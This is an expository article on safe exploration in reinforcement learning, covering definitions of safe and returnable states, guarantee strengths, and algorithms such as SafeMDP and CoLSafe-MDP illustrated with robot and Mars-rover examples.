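# How autonomous systems can safely explore new capabilities when they may act only from a safe state

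## What it means to explore only from a safe state

Safe exploration is the problem of how a machine can learn what its actions do without causing damage. It arises for any system that keeps learning while it works, such as a robot, the controller of a chemical plant or a software agent with access to live servers. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, a 2011 workshop paper by Moldovan and Abbeel, mentions a self-driving car that meets rain or snow. The car has to check how well its brakes work now, but it should do so only when it is safe. A skid at low speed on a straight, empty road does no harm, but braking the same way on a bend with a lorry close behind may cause a crash.

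The vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a system that acts step by step. A state is everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what happens next. For the car, this includes the speed, the wet asphalt and the lorry. In each state $s$ the system takes an action $a$, and a new state $s'$ follows with some probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which the system does not know at the start. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in each state. Reinforcement learning methods improve a policy by trial. After each action the system receives a number, the reward, and the method adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward. Exploration means taking an action to learn what it does, whether or not it looks like the best one. The system gains a capability, which is an effect it can reliably produce with its own actions, together with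 the conditions under which it can do so, such as stopping within twenty metres from 40 km/h on wet asphalt.

Ordinary exploration methods take no account of danger. The simplest, epsilon-greedy, usually takes the action that looks best but picks one at random with a small probability ε. With ε at 1 per cent and ten decisions a second, a car would act at random about once every ten seconds. R-max is arguably worse. It assigns the highest possible reward to every action it has not yet tried often enough, so the policy favours unfamiliar actions, including dangerous ones such as steering off a quay, until the data correct these estimates. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) names both methods as examples of this problem and adds that more sophisticated methods, which follow a coherent plan over many steps, could do even more harm than random actions.

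Moldovan and Abbeel showed the effect in a small simulation. An explorer moves on a grid whose squares have heights from 1 to 5. It can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of the squares around it. The R-max explorer gets stuck in pits. A version that moves only where the heights seen so far guarantee a way back uncovers the whole region it started in. The evidence is a few runs shown as pictures, without statistics, but the mechanism is clear enough.

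### Three readings of "safe state"

A system that is breaking no safety limit may still be unable to get back to where it started. For example, a warehouse robot might start at the top of a ramp, where its charger is, and be able to roll down the ramp but not climb it. If it rolls down to see what is there, it still breaks no limit at the bottom, because it is upright, has hit nothing and has a half-full battery. But it can't get back to the charger.

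The top of the ramp was safe on both readings as long as the robot stayed on the upper floor, but one of the actions available there was unsafe. *Guardian* (2025), a reinforcement learning method, represents this with a yes-or-no test $g(s,a)$ that marks each action as allowed or forbidden in each state, so the set of allowed actions changes as the system moves.

With a goods lift next to the ramp, the robot can return to exactly where it started, but it may have knocked a box of glasses off a shelf on the way down. On the strictest reading, a state is safe to explore from only if no possible result of the trial, however unlikely, leaves the system or its surroundings worse off. This reading requires a measure of "worse", which somebody has to choose before the trial. For example, a robot stranded undamaged at the bottom of a ramp without a lift is no worse off if the measure counts only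 breakages, but much worse off if it counts the places the robot can still reach.

A safe state is one that breaks no safety limit and from which the system can stay within the limits. A car doing 100 km/h ten metres from a wall may have broken no limit yet, but it isn't in a safe state because it can no longer avoid the wall. The safe set contains the states, or pairs of state and action, that someone has so far proved or judged safe. A state is returnable if the system can get from it back to the safe set by passing only through safe states. An action is irreversible if no later action available to the system can cancel its effects. Rolling down a ramp that the system can't climb is therefore irreversible until it has another way back up, such as a lift.

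The 2011 workshop paper gives three formulations of safety, which roughly match these readings. In the first, an expert may list the safe states. For a robot helicopter, these are ranges of pitch, roll, speed and so on within which it would land safely if somebody shut off the controls, so the list already accounts for recovery. In the second, the system must remain where it can return to its start, like a crawler robot that must not get stuck in earthquake rubble. In the third, the system's expected reward must stay above a floor, which suits a chemical plant that tunes its process while revenue still has to cover expenses.

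In their 2012 conference paper *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel went further and argued that safety is a property of policies and that no list of safe states or state-action pairs can capture it. In their counter-example, two policies start with the same action and pass through the same state, but one keeps a way home with probability 0.8 and the other is certain to reach a dead end. Safety depends on how often a policy visits each state as well as which states it visits. This objection matters when each visit carries a small risk, but if the safe set contains only risk-free pairs, repeating them adds no risk.

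In another example from the same paper, only one of two routes leads home from a certain state, and the system considers each equally likely to be the right one. A way back exists, but the system doesn't know which route it is, so it risks being unable to return if it enters that state. To count a state as returnable, the system must therefore be able to identify a policy that leads back, using what it knows at the time.

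Software engineers have similarly distinguished between the state a system reaches and how it gets there. *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Diemert and Weber, 2022) defines safety for systems that change their own configuration while they run. It uses the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of a hazard as a state or set of conditions that will lead to an accident in worst-case surroundings. An adaptation option, meaning the new configuration, is safe if applying it does not bring the system into a hazardous state or contribute to one. An adaptation action, meaning the switch itself, is safe if executing it does not cause or contribute to a hazard. An adaptation is safe if all its options and actions are safe.

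The running example is a water heater, which is hazardous whenever its outflow exceeds 90 °C for more than two seconds. One very aggressive controller setting suits only fast inflow colder than 2 °C, as in a northern town. Nobody has shown this setting to be safe under other conditions, which is a good reason to count the surroundings as part of the state.

### When some states have no way out

The ramp makes the robot's environment non-ergodic. Moldovan and Abbeel call an environment ergodic if the agent can get from any state to any other by following some policy, or informally, if "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". Most environments in which physical machines work are not ergodic. For example, a crashed helicopter cannot get itself back into the air.

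Moldovan and Abbeel complained that authors present ergodicity as a harmless technical assumption when most guarantees about exploration depend on it. The argument for such a guarantee is usually that the explorer tries each action in each state often enough to estimate what it does. Each bad try loses some reward and the time it takes to get back, but the number of tries is finite, so the total loss is finite too, and afterwards the policy is close to the best one. Without ergodicity, there may be no way back, and a single bad try can then lose all the reward that would have followed and prevent the remaining tries.

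Average reward per trip can hide the risk of permanent loss. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per time step. The short route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, where the robot has a 1 per cent chance of being destroyed on each trip. The long route takes 20 steps and avoids the crowd. The short route averages about 89 points per trip and the long one 80, so a method that maximises average reward per trip chooses the short route. A robot that always takes it has slightly less than an even chance of surviving 69 trips, and over an unlimited run it will almost surely be destroyed. Its expected lifetime total is about 8,900 points, which a robot on the long route passes with its 112th delivery.

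Baumann and colleagues also show that learning does not need full ergodicity. It can be enough that every state is escapable, meaning that the system can get from it to the states where the best policy operates. A wrecked system fails even this weaker condition because it cannot get back to those states.

### How strong a guarantee

Researchers use "safe" for guarantees of very different strength. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions an older survey that divides constraints into soft, probabilistic and hard. For exploration, four strengths are worth distinguishing.

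The strongest is certainty at every step. With $c(s_t,a_t)$ for the safety cost of the action at time $t$ and $\xi$ for the limit, the condition is

$$\mathbb{P}\left[c(s_t,a_t)\le \xi\right]=1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, connect this form of hard constraint with planetary exploration and medical treatment. The yes-or-no test in *Guardian* is another example. Moldovan and Abbeel point out, for the case of a guaranteed return, that there is nearly always a tiny chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks the machine, so demanding certainty can rule out every policy. Proofs of certainty for physical machines hold relative to a model that leaves such sequences out.

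A high-probability guarantee over the whole run allows for them. With $C$ for the safe states and $\delta$ for a small probability of failure, it reads

$$\mathbb{P}\left[s_t\in C \text{ for all } t\le T\right]\ge 1-\delta.$$

How strong this condition is depends on what counts as a run. If a run is a single trip and $\delta$ is 1 per cent, the delivery robot in the crowd satisfies the condition every time. An exploring system needs a guarantee that covers all of its learning. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive such a guarantee, under regularity conditions, for an algorithm that checks each plan against a finite set of sampled guesses about how the world behaves.

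A cost budget is weaker. It caps the expected total of the safety costs,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le \xi,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, makes later costs count for less. It is popular in part because it has the same mathematical form as the reward. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and each unsafe step costs 1, without discounting. One policy is unsafe for exactly one step in every run. Another is perfectly safe in 99 runs out of 100 and unsafe from start to finish in the remaining one. Both average one unsafe step per run and a budget of 1 admits both, although one of them breaks the limit every time and the other in 1 per cent of runs. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, accordingly treat the two kinds of constraint as not equivalent.

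The probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, as Wachi and colleagues explain. An undiscounted budget of 0.01 unsafe steps per run therefore keeps the probability of any violation to at most 1 per cent. But it also rules out the policy that was unsafe in only one run out of 100, which meets the 1 per cent limit but averages one unsafe step per run.

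At least for exploration, timing is a bigger problem for the cost budget than averaging, because exploration happens during training. Wachi and colleagues separate algorithms that are safe during training from those that are safe only once learning has converged. Of the algorithms in their table that learn by acting and use a plain cost budget, only DOPE has a guarantee during training. Mestres and colleagues have since built a method that, with high probability, keeps the violation during training below a bound set by estimation error. They apply it to a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that these experiments do not meet all the assumptions of the proof.

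No-regression, by contrast, requires only that a completed trial leave the system no worse, on a stated measure, than it was before. The measure may dip during the trial, and a system that started in poor shape may stay that way. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a mapping study of reliability research, describes the "transactional no-regression" of STRATUS, a set of software agents that operate cloud services, as a kind of rollback mechanism. It also reports that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from repositories and testbeds. A brief dip may be tolerable on a server that can return to its last good configuration, but the car on ice could crash during it.

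### What earns permission

Amodei and colleagues listed safe exploration as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. They classed it among failures in which the designers specify the right objective but the system acts on too little knowledge. For example, an office-cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies but must not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. They also argued that even a little knowledge helps a lot. Someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs to know almost nothing about them to see which is safer.

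Engineers at the time often coped by hard-coding, for instance with a routine that takes over whenever a helicopter comes too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues accepted this where only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all, and doubted that it would do for a power grid. They listed six other routes:

- objectives that penalise rare disasters;
- demonstrations by experts;
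- exploration in simulation;
- free exploration inside a region where the worst action is recoverable or does bounded harm;
- a trusted policy that limits trials to what it can recover from;
- checking risky actions with a human, who may be too slow or face too many requests.

This list includes undoing an action only as one way to define the recoverable region. The standard was also looser than the strictest reading of a safe state. It ruled out exploratory actions whose bad consequences "outweigh the long-term value of exploration", so it allowed a loss if the system learned enough from it.

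They called it arguably the most studied of their five problems. Ten years later, Vignola and colleagues still describe it as a fundamental challenge that limits real-world deployment. On the software side, *Modeling Safe Adaptation Spaces for Self-Adaptive Systems Using Contextual Safety Concept Trees* (Kreutz, Weiss and Trapp, 2025) calls verifying the safety of self-adaptive systems an unresolved research challenge.

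Diemert and Weber sort adaptations by the evidence that supports them. Some adaptations cannot affect the safety functions. If an independent monitor closes the valve and cuts the heater's power in time, for example, the controller may adapt freely. For others, engineers test every option before deployment, either for all conditions or for conditions that the system must then confirm on site. The difficult case, which a system exploring a new capability will often face, is when nobody can list the options in advance. If the heater's controller is a neural network that the system keeps rewriting, the system has to evaluate each candidate in simulated scenarios while it runs, and it resets the controller if the water spends too long close to the limit. Diemert and Weber concede that in this case it remains uncertain whether the chosen option is safe.

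A system that explores only from a safe state needs a permission rule, a test that a proposed action must pass before the system executes it. Approaches differ in what they require before the system may try an action it does not yet understand. One approach requires proof. The system starts from a safe seed, a small safe set that it receives before it learns anything, and tries only what it can show to be safe, as in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016). Another requires a fallback policy, trusted in advance, and lets the system try things as long as the fallback can still take over and keep it within the limits. A third lets the system try whatever it can reverse afterwards. The last relies on knowledge that others have already gained, which the system takes from records of past behaviour or from a mentor, a person or trusted system that shows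 a safe action when asked.

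## Exploring only states proved safe and returnable

The most cautious permission rule lets a system enter a state only when the system can prove, from data it has already gathered, that the state is within the safety limits and that it can get back out. This protects even the first visit, which matters when a single bad trial can wreck the machine. Because the system makes only moves it has cleared beforehand, nobody has to build a trusted controller to save it from its mistakes. The best-developed versions come with a proof that the system will eventually clear almost every state that any method could clear under the same assumptions, so its caution does not confine it to where it started.

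### A way home with a chosen probability

Moldovan and Abbeel built their 2012 method around the way home. Their explorer doesn't know exactly how its environment works, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each way the environment might be. Suppose an operator may recall the explorer at a random time $T$. It may follow an outbound policy $\pi_o$ only if there is a return policy $\pi_r$ that would then bring it back to its home state $s_0$ with at least a chosen probability $\eta$, the safety level:

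$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Pr\left(\text{reach } s_0 \text{ from } s_T \text{ by following } \pi_r\right)\right]\ge\eta.$$

The average is taken over the belief and over the states the explorer might be in when it is recalled. At a level of 0.98, a robot helicopter learning to fly could land safely with probability 0.98 whenever its operator ended the experiment. The explorer follows the policy that should uncover the most among those that pass this test.

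Determining exactly whether any policy passes is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it in reasonable time on every large problem. Moldovan and Abbeel proved this by translating a classic logic puzzle into a safe exploration problem. Solving the puzzle means finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of clauses, and in their translation a way home exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

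Averaging the belief into a single model and planning the return in that model can overstate the chance of getting back. In one of their grid worlds, the explorer can drop to a lower square, but its way back leads over a square whose height it hasn't seen. One of the five possible heights is too high to climb, so the true chance of getting back is 0.8. In the averaged model, each attempt to climb succeeds with probability 0.8 and the explorer may try as often as it likes, so the return looks certain. But the square's height is fixed, so if it is too high to climb, every attempt will fail.

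Moldovan and Abbeel keep the averaged model but charge a penalty for each uncertain move. With $P$ for the true transition probability, which the explorer doesn't know, and $p$ for its average under the belief, the penalty is

$$\sigma(s,a)=\sum_{s'}\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(0,\;P(s'\mid s,a)-p(s'\mid s,a)\right)\right].$$

The estimate with the penalty provably never exceeds the true chance of return. For the climb, the penalty is −0.32, so the estimate $v$ satisfies $v=-0.32+0.8+0.2v$, which gives $v=0.6$. The explorer therefore assumes a 40 per cent risk of getting stuck when the real risk is 20 per cent. The estimate errs on the safe side and is much easier to compute than the true chance. The explorer solves one planning problem for the return and another for the way out, then solves both again after every step.

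In randomly generated grids of 10 by 10 to 40 by 40 squares, explorers with the safety constraint uncovered more of the map than explorers without it, because an explorer stuck at the bottom of a pit learns nothing more.

The larger test used real height data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into cells of 20 by 20 metres. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 5 degrees and descend slopes of up to 45 degrees, and it moved for 15,000 steps. The table shows how much each explorer reduced uncertainty about the heights (measured as entropy) and how long it took to plan each step.

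| Safety level | Uncertainty removed | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 s |
| No safety constraint | 3,214 | 1.62 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the rover at the 0.98 level learned more than twice as much. A rover that used the averaged model without the penalty did as badly as the unconstrained one, although its level was also set to 0.98. A level of 1.0 was impossible on this terrain.

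Planning takes 5.86 seconds a step, or about 24 hours for the whole run of 15,000 steps. That is acceptable for a rover that needs many minutes to cross a cell, but too slow for a machine that decides ten times a second. The 0.98 level applies separately to each new plan, so the total risk over the run can exceed 2 per cent. Moldovan and Abbeel also did not prove that their explorer would eventually cover all the ground it could safely reach.

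### Certifying one state from another

Both gaps can be closed under stronger assumptions. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues worked out the central idea for a simpler problem in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). One of their applications was electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a physician wants to find the pattern that best helps a patient recover from injury without ever applying one that hurts. Their algorithm, SafeOpt, starts from patterns known to be harmless and assumes that similar patterns have similar effects, so good results with one pattern can show that a slightly different one is safe too.

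SafeOpt treats the choices as independent, so after one pattern the physician can apply any other that the algorithm has cleared. A rover, however, can only drive to a neighbouring cell and may be unable to drive back. Sui and colleagues acknowledged that leaving out such movement gave them simpler algorithms and stronger guarantees than Moldovan and Abbeel's. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* accounts for it. Its algorithm, SafeMDP, works with a finite set of states and a known function $f(s,a)$ that gives the state reached by taking action $a$ in state $s$. The system does not know the safety measure $r(s)$, such as the grip of the ground, which must never fall below a threshold $h$.

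SafeMDP begins with a seed set of safe states, $S_0$. Every state in the seed must satisfy the limit, and the system must be able to get from any seed state to any other without leaving the seed. A single state is enough if the system has an action that keeps it there.

From the seed, the system takes noisy measurements of $r$ and fits a Gaussian process to them. This is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby states have correlated values, so each measurement narrows the range of plausible values at the state where the system took it and, to a lesser extent, around it. For every state the model gives a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and from these the algorithm forms a confidence interval:

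$$Q_t(s)=\left[\mu_{t-1}(s)\pm\sqrt{\beta_t}\,\sigma_{t-1}(s)\right].$$

It keeps only the overlap of all the intervals computed so far for a state, so a later measurement can't reopen a question that an earlier one settled. The ends of this overlap are the lower bound $l_t(s)$ and the upper bound $u_t(s)$. The factor $\beta_t$ sets the caution. For the proof it has to be

$$\beta_t=2B+300\,\gamma_t\log^3(t/\delta),$$

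where $B$ limits how irregular the safety measure can be, $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements can carry about it, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability of failure. These intervals are enormous. With $\gamma_t$ at 1, a single measurement and $\delta$ at 0.05, the formula puts each end about 90 standard deviations from the mean.

The step from measured states to new ones relies on a Lipschitz constant $L$, a limit on how much the safety measure can change per unit of distance. With $d(s,s')$ for the distance between two states, and $\hat S_{t-1}$ for the safe set after the previous round, a state $s$ passes if some $s'$ in that set satisfies

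$$l_t(s')-L\,d(s,s')\ge h.$$

A state $s$ passes if $r$ would still meet the threshold there even if it had its lowest plausible value at $s'$ and fell as steeply as it can on the way to $s$. The states that pass form the set $S_t$.

Passing this test does not yet open a state to the system. A reachability operator picks out the states that the system can enter in one step from a set $X$,

$$R^{\text{reach}}(X)=X\cup\{s:\; s=f(s',a)\text{ for some } s'\in X \text{ and some } a\},$$

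and a returnability operator adds to $X$ the states in $S$ from which one step leads back into it:

$$R^{\text{ret}}(S,X)=X\cup\{s\in S:\; f(s,a)\in X\text{ for some } a\}.$$

The algorithm applies the second operator repeatedly until the result stops changing. This also finds return routes of many steps, which go only through states that have passed the safety test. A state joins the new safe set, $\hat S_t$, only if it belongs to $S_t$, the system can enter it in one step from the previous safe set, and the system can return from it to that set through states that have passed the test.

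To decide where to measure next, the system considers only expanders, which are states in the safe set where a good result could certify a new state. A state $s$ is an expander if $u_t(s)-L\,d(s,s')\ge h$ for at least one state $s'$ that has not passed yet. The system picks the expander with the widest interval, drives there by the shortest safe route, measures, and starts the next round. It stops when no expander's interval is wider than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$.

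### A corridor with a step in it

Suppose a robot is in a corridor where some of the floor may be rotten. The safety measure is the load the floor can bear beyond the robot's own weight, in units of 100 kg, so the threshold $h$ is 0. The measure changes by at most one unit per metre, so $L$ is 1. States 0, 1 and 2 lie in a row, 1 m apart. The robot starts at state 0, where its measurements give a lower bound of 1.5 on this measure.

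The bound certifies state 1, because 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, which is above 0, but not state 2, because 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. The floor at state 2 may be sound, but the robot's measurements don't rule out a collapse. The robot can roll both ways between states 0 and 1, so state 1 joins the safe set. State 1 is also an expander if its upper bound is at least 1, since a measurement that high would certify state 2.

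The robot drives to state 1 and measures a lower bound of 1.2. Because 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, state 2 now passes the safety test and the floor will hold. But state 2 lies at the foot of a step that the robot can roll off but can't climb. No action leads back from it, so the permission rule doesn't allow the move.

A conference reviewer of *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* asked why a system that is always in a safe state needs to be able to return. At the foot of the step, the robot would be unharmed but stranded, like the warehouse robot at the bottom of its ramp. If the only way onward were over rotten floor, it could not explore any further.

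A lift at state 3, another metre along, might bring the robot back to state 1. State 2 would then have a return route, but only through state 3, which the robot would have to certify from state 1. State 3 is 2 m away, so certifying it requires a lower bound of 2 at state 1, and the robot has only 1.2. The robot could learn more about state 3 from state 2, but it is not allowed to enter state 2 until it has certified state 3. It therefore stays upstairs, even if the lift works and the floor is sound all the way.

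SafeMDP can also be needlessly slow. In a chain of $m$ states, the current lower bounds may already be good enough to certify each state from the one before, yet SafeMDP adds only one state per round and needs $m-1$ rounds. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause point this out in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* and apply the operators repeatedly within a round, which certifies the whole chain in one round. Their algorithm, GoOSE, also takes a suggestion from another learning algorithm and investigates only what it needs to decide whether that suggestion is safe, instead of trying to certify every state.

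### Why the proof holds, and what "complete" means

The safety proof is a short induction. Every state in the seed satisfies the limit by assumption. Suppose that every state certified so far does too, and that a new state $s$ passes the test because of some state $z$ in the safe set. If the confidence intervals contain the true values, then $r(z)\ge l_t(z)$. The safety measure can fall by at most $L\,d(s,z)$ between the two states, so

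$$r(s)\;\ge\; r(z)-L\,d(s,z)\;\ge\; l_t(z)-L\,d(s,z)\;\ge\; h.$$

The new state therefore also satisfies the limit, and the same argument applies to the next one. By a similar argument, the system can always return to the seed. A certified route leads from a new state to the previous safe set, another leads from there to the set before that, and so on back to the seed.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, all the intervals contain the true values in all states and all rounds, and then no step of the induction can fail. Because the argument depends on chance only here, the total risk is the same whether a system explores for an hour or a year, which is a much stronger guarantee than one that allows a new 2 per cent risk with each plan. The guarantee holds only if $L$ is large enough, and a reviewer objected that designers rarely know $L$ and that obstacles break the assumption altogether.

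The second half of the theorem concerns how far the system gets. Write $\overline{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$ for all the states that one could clear from the seed, round after round, by someone who knows the safety measure to within $\varepsilon$ wherever the system has been. $\overline{R}_0(S_0)$ is the same set for someone who knows it perfectly. Exploration is complete if the final safe set lies between the two:

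$$\overline{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)\subseteq\hat S\subseteq\overline{R}_0(S_0).$$

Suppose the corridor had no step, the true value at state 1 were 1.05 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1. With the exact value, SafeMDP would certify state 2, since 1.05 − 1 is above 0. If it had estimated the value only to within 0.1, its lower bound could be 0.95, which is too low to certify state 2 because 0.95 − 1 is below 0. SafeMDP could then stop at state 1 and still count as complete. Completeness also doesn't require the system to find safe states on the far side of an unsafe gap, because they belong to neither set.

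SafeMDP gets there after a finite number of measurements, which grows with the size of the reachable area and roughly with $1/\varepsilon^2$.

### The rover on finer ground

The SafeMDP experiment used a 120 by 70 m area in the same part of Mars as Moldovan and Abbeel's, but with cells of 1 m instead of 20 m. The simulated rover could climb slopes of up to 30 degrees, but the algorithm set the limit at 25 to leave a margin, which allows a rise of about 47 cm from one cell to the next. Safety here depends on the direction of travel, so the algorithm certifies moves between cells instead of cells. The rover started on flat ground between a hill it couldn't climb and a crater it couldn't leave.

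In 525 rounds, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the area that the rover could safely reach. It went round the crater and left the hill alone. Four other explorers show what each part of the method contributes:

- Without the returnability test, the rover never attempted too steep a climb, but it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target.
- Without the slope limit, it crossed the rim of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
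- A rover that moved at random also ended with an unsafe move.
- Without the preference for expanders, the rover stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of rounds.

This is good evidence that the parts should be used together, though it comes from one patch of terrain and does not test the theorem. The experiment fixed $\beta_t$ at 2, so the interval extends only 1.4 standard deviations either side of the mean. If the model is right, the true value lies below the interval's lower end about 8 per cent of the time. The experiment also used the intervals directly to decide which moves were safe, and used the Lipschitz constant only to find expanders.

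The theorem's settings would have been impractical. With the experiment's noise and accuracy, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\gamma_t = 1$, the theorem's formula allows for more than 200 million measurements even if only one state is reachable.

The model's other settings, such as the distance over which heights are similar, needed tuning so that the rover would stay safe and still explore a reasonable amount. A reviewer asked how to choose these settings for terrain whose heights are unknown. Two reviewers also noted the lack of a direct comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's method. The claim that SafeMDP needs less computing therefore rests on the algorithm's structure, not on measured times.

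### A cheaper estimate with a wider margin

The computation needed to update a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes a thousand times the computation. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replace the Gaussian process with the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a weighted average of the measurements within a fixed distance $\lambda$ of a state. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, stores a few running totals for each state. A new measurement changes only the totals of states within $\lambda$ of it, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of measurements.

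The reachability and returnability operators and the induction stay the same. The new estimator requires a known Lipschitz constant but not the additional limit $B$ on the irregularity of the safety measure. After the safety exploration, the algorithm learns a policy that achieves nearly the highest reward available within the safe set.

The cost lies in the error bound, which has the form

$$|\hat r(s)-r(s)|\le L\lambda+\text{a noise term that shrinks with more data}.$$

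More measurements never shrink the term $L\lambda$, because an average over neighbouring states may differ from the value at the state itself. In the corridor, with $\lambda$ at 1 m, the lower bound at state 0 would always stay at least 1 below the estimate. Certifying state 1 requires subtracting another 1, so the estimate at state 0 would have to reach 2. If the floor at state 0 measured 1.6, the robot could never certify state 1, however often it repeated the measurement. A smaller $\lambda$ reduces this margin, but each measurement then helps estimate fewer states. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm expands the safe set more conservatively and needs more rounds.

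On a 40-by-40 grid of Martian terrain, CoLSafe-MDP finished exploring in 0.79 seconds, while SNO-MDP, an earlier algorithm that uses Gaussian processes, took 10.73 seconds. SNO-MDP broke the safety limit once, and CoLSafe-MDP never did. With the reward-seeking phase included, CoLSafe-MDP took about 36 seconds and SNO-MDP about 87.

They also report 1,979 certified safe states against 674, but this comparison deserves little weight. A 40-by-40 grid has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe, so 1,979 can't be a count of different cells. The version of SNO-MDP they used also stops expanding the safe set early, once the best policy it has found heads for the interior. The saving in time is more convincing, since it follows from how the estimator works. Its value depends on the machine. Ten seconds of computing matter little on a rover if the extra rounds add hours of driving, but they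 matter a lot on a small processor that has to decide in real time.

### Knowing where every action leads

SafeMDP still assumes that the system knows where each action leads from each state, and this is the assumption that matters most for a system that explores new capabilities. SafeMDP receives the function $f(s,a)$ as an input and learns only which states are safe. CoLSafe-MDP makes the same assumption. The simulated rover knows that a move to the left takes it exactly one cell to the left, and has to find out only where the slope permits the move. The model does not account for loose sand that makes the wheels slip.

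The returnability test depends entirely on this knowledge. The robot in the corridor doesn't roll off the step because $f$ lists no climb back up. If $f$ wrongly listed one, the permission rule would let the robot go down, and it would be stranded even though everything it had proved about the floor was true. Moldovan and Abbeel's method requires less prior knowledge, since its belief can cover whether a climb will succeed, but it needs heavier planning and gives a weaker guarantee.

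SafeMDP can widen the conditions under which a system uses a capability it already has. For example, a rover that knows how to drive can learn where it is allowed to drive. But SafeMDP can't discover what an unfamiliar action does. The permission rule tests the state that an action leads to, and if $f$ has no entry for the action, the rule has no state to test, so the system is never allowed to try it.

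## Proving safety when the effects of actions are unknown

SafeMDP assumes that the effects of actions are known in advance, but a system that tries unfamiliar actions has to learn where they lead, the function $f(s,a)$, by acting. This is harder than learning which states are safe. If a rover misjudges the grip in one cell, the error affects that cell and its neighbours. Errors about where actions lead add up along a return path, because each action starts where the last one ended. A robot that turns 5 degrees too far is almost 90 cm off course after driving 10 m.

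The system also has to plan its return with the same model that the trial is meant to correct. If the model overstates how well a car brakes, it can wrongly predict that the car will stop in time after approaching a wall at speed. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) describes this as a coupling between learning and safety. A system needs data to estimate how it moves, but the data it can safely collect depends on how it moves.

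If a system must know that an action is safe before trying it, it can learn the effects of new actions only with some prior knowledge. Methods for this problem start with a set of states or actions already known to be safe, and add an assumption that lets the system infer what an action would do in one situation from what it has observed in another.

### Bounding what an untried action can do

In 2019, Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, solved a version without chance, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. Their robot doesn't know $f$, but it knows two constants. $L_s$ limits how much the result of an action can change from one state to another, and $L_a$ limits how much the result can change from one action to another. Every move the robot has recorded then restricts the results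 of moves it hasn't tried. If action $a'$ took it from $s'$ to $s''$, the result of action $a$ in state $s$ must satisfy

$$d\left(f(s,a),\,s''\right)\le L_s\,d(s,s')+L_a\,d(a,a').$$

Each recorded move limits the unknown result to a circle around that move's own result, so the unknown result must lie where all the circles overlap. The algorithm adds a state to the safe set if the robot has at least one action there whose possible results are all already in the set. It repeats this test until no more states pass. The robot may try an action only if all its possible results lie in the safe set.

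Suppose a robot on a straight track can already move safely between −3 m and 2 m, its safe set, and $L_s$ is 1.5. It has recorded that a certain backward push takes it from 2 m to 1 m. At 2.5 m, the same push must end within 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 m of the 1 m mark, which is inside the safe set. So 2.5 m is safe, although the robot has never been there. At 3.5 m, the push could end anywhere between −1.25 m and 3.25 m, so this position fails the test at first but passes once the safe set has grown to 3.25 m. Repeating the test extends the safe set to just under 4 m, because at 4 m the push might not move the robot back at all.

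The constant $L_a$ lets the robot approach a new action in small steps. If it has pushed with a force of 10 newtons, it can bound the effect of pushing with 11. But it can't usefully bound the effect of an action unlike any it has tried, such as using a gripper for the first time. Almost any result remains possible, so the rule doesn't allow the trial.

Bıyık and colleagues prove that the set stays safe each time it grows. The guarantee holds with certainty as long as the two constants are at least as large as the true ones. They don't prove that the robot will eventually cover everything it could. Safety here means the robot can return to the seed, so damage along the way counts only if it prevents that return.

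In each trial, the robot reaches a state using moves whose results it knows, then takes a single action whose result is uncertain. It picks the action that it expects to rule out the largest number of possible results per step, counting results across all states and actions.

Bıyık and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots that jump along a line. In the first test, the ground gets muddier away from the centre until the robot can no longer move. A robot that jumped at random got stuck after a few actions, while robots using safe exploration methods did not. In the second test, the robot could make only short jumps on hilly ground. One method they compared with theirs always chose the action likely to enlarge the safe set most. It expanded the set almost to the limit on one side, then stayed near that edge from its 220th action until the run ended at 2,000 actions, and it hardly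 explored the other side. Bıyık and colleagues' method did better, but it hadn't found the whole safe range after 600 actions either.

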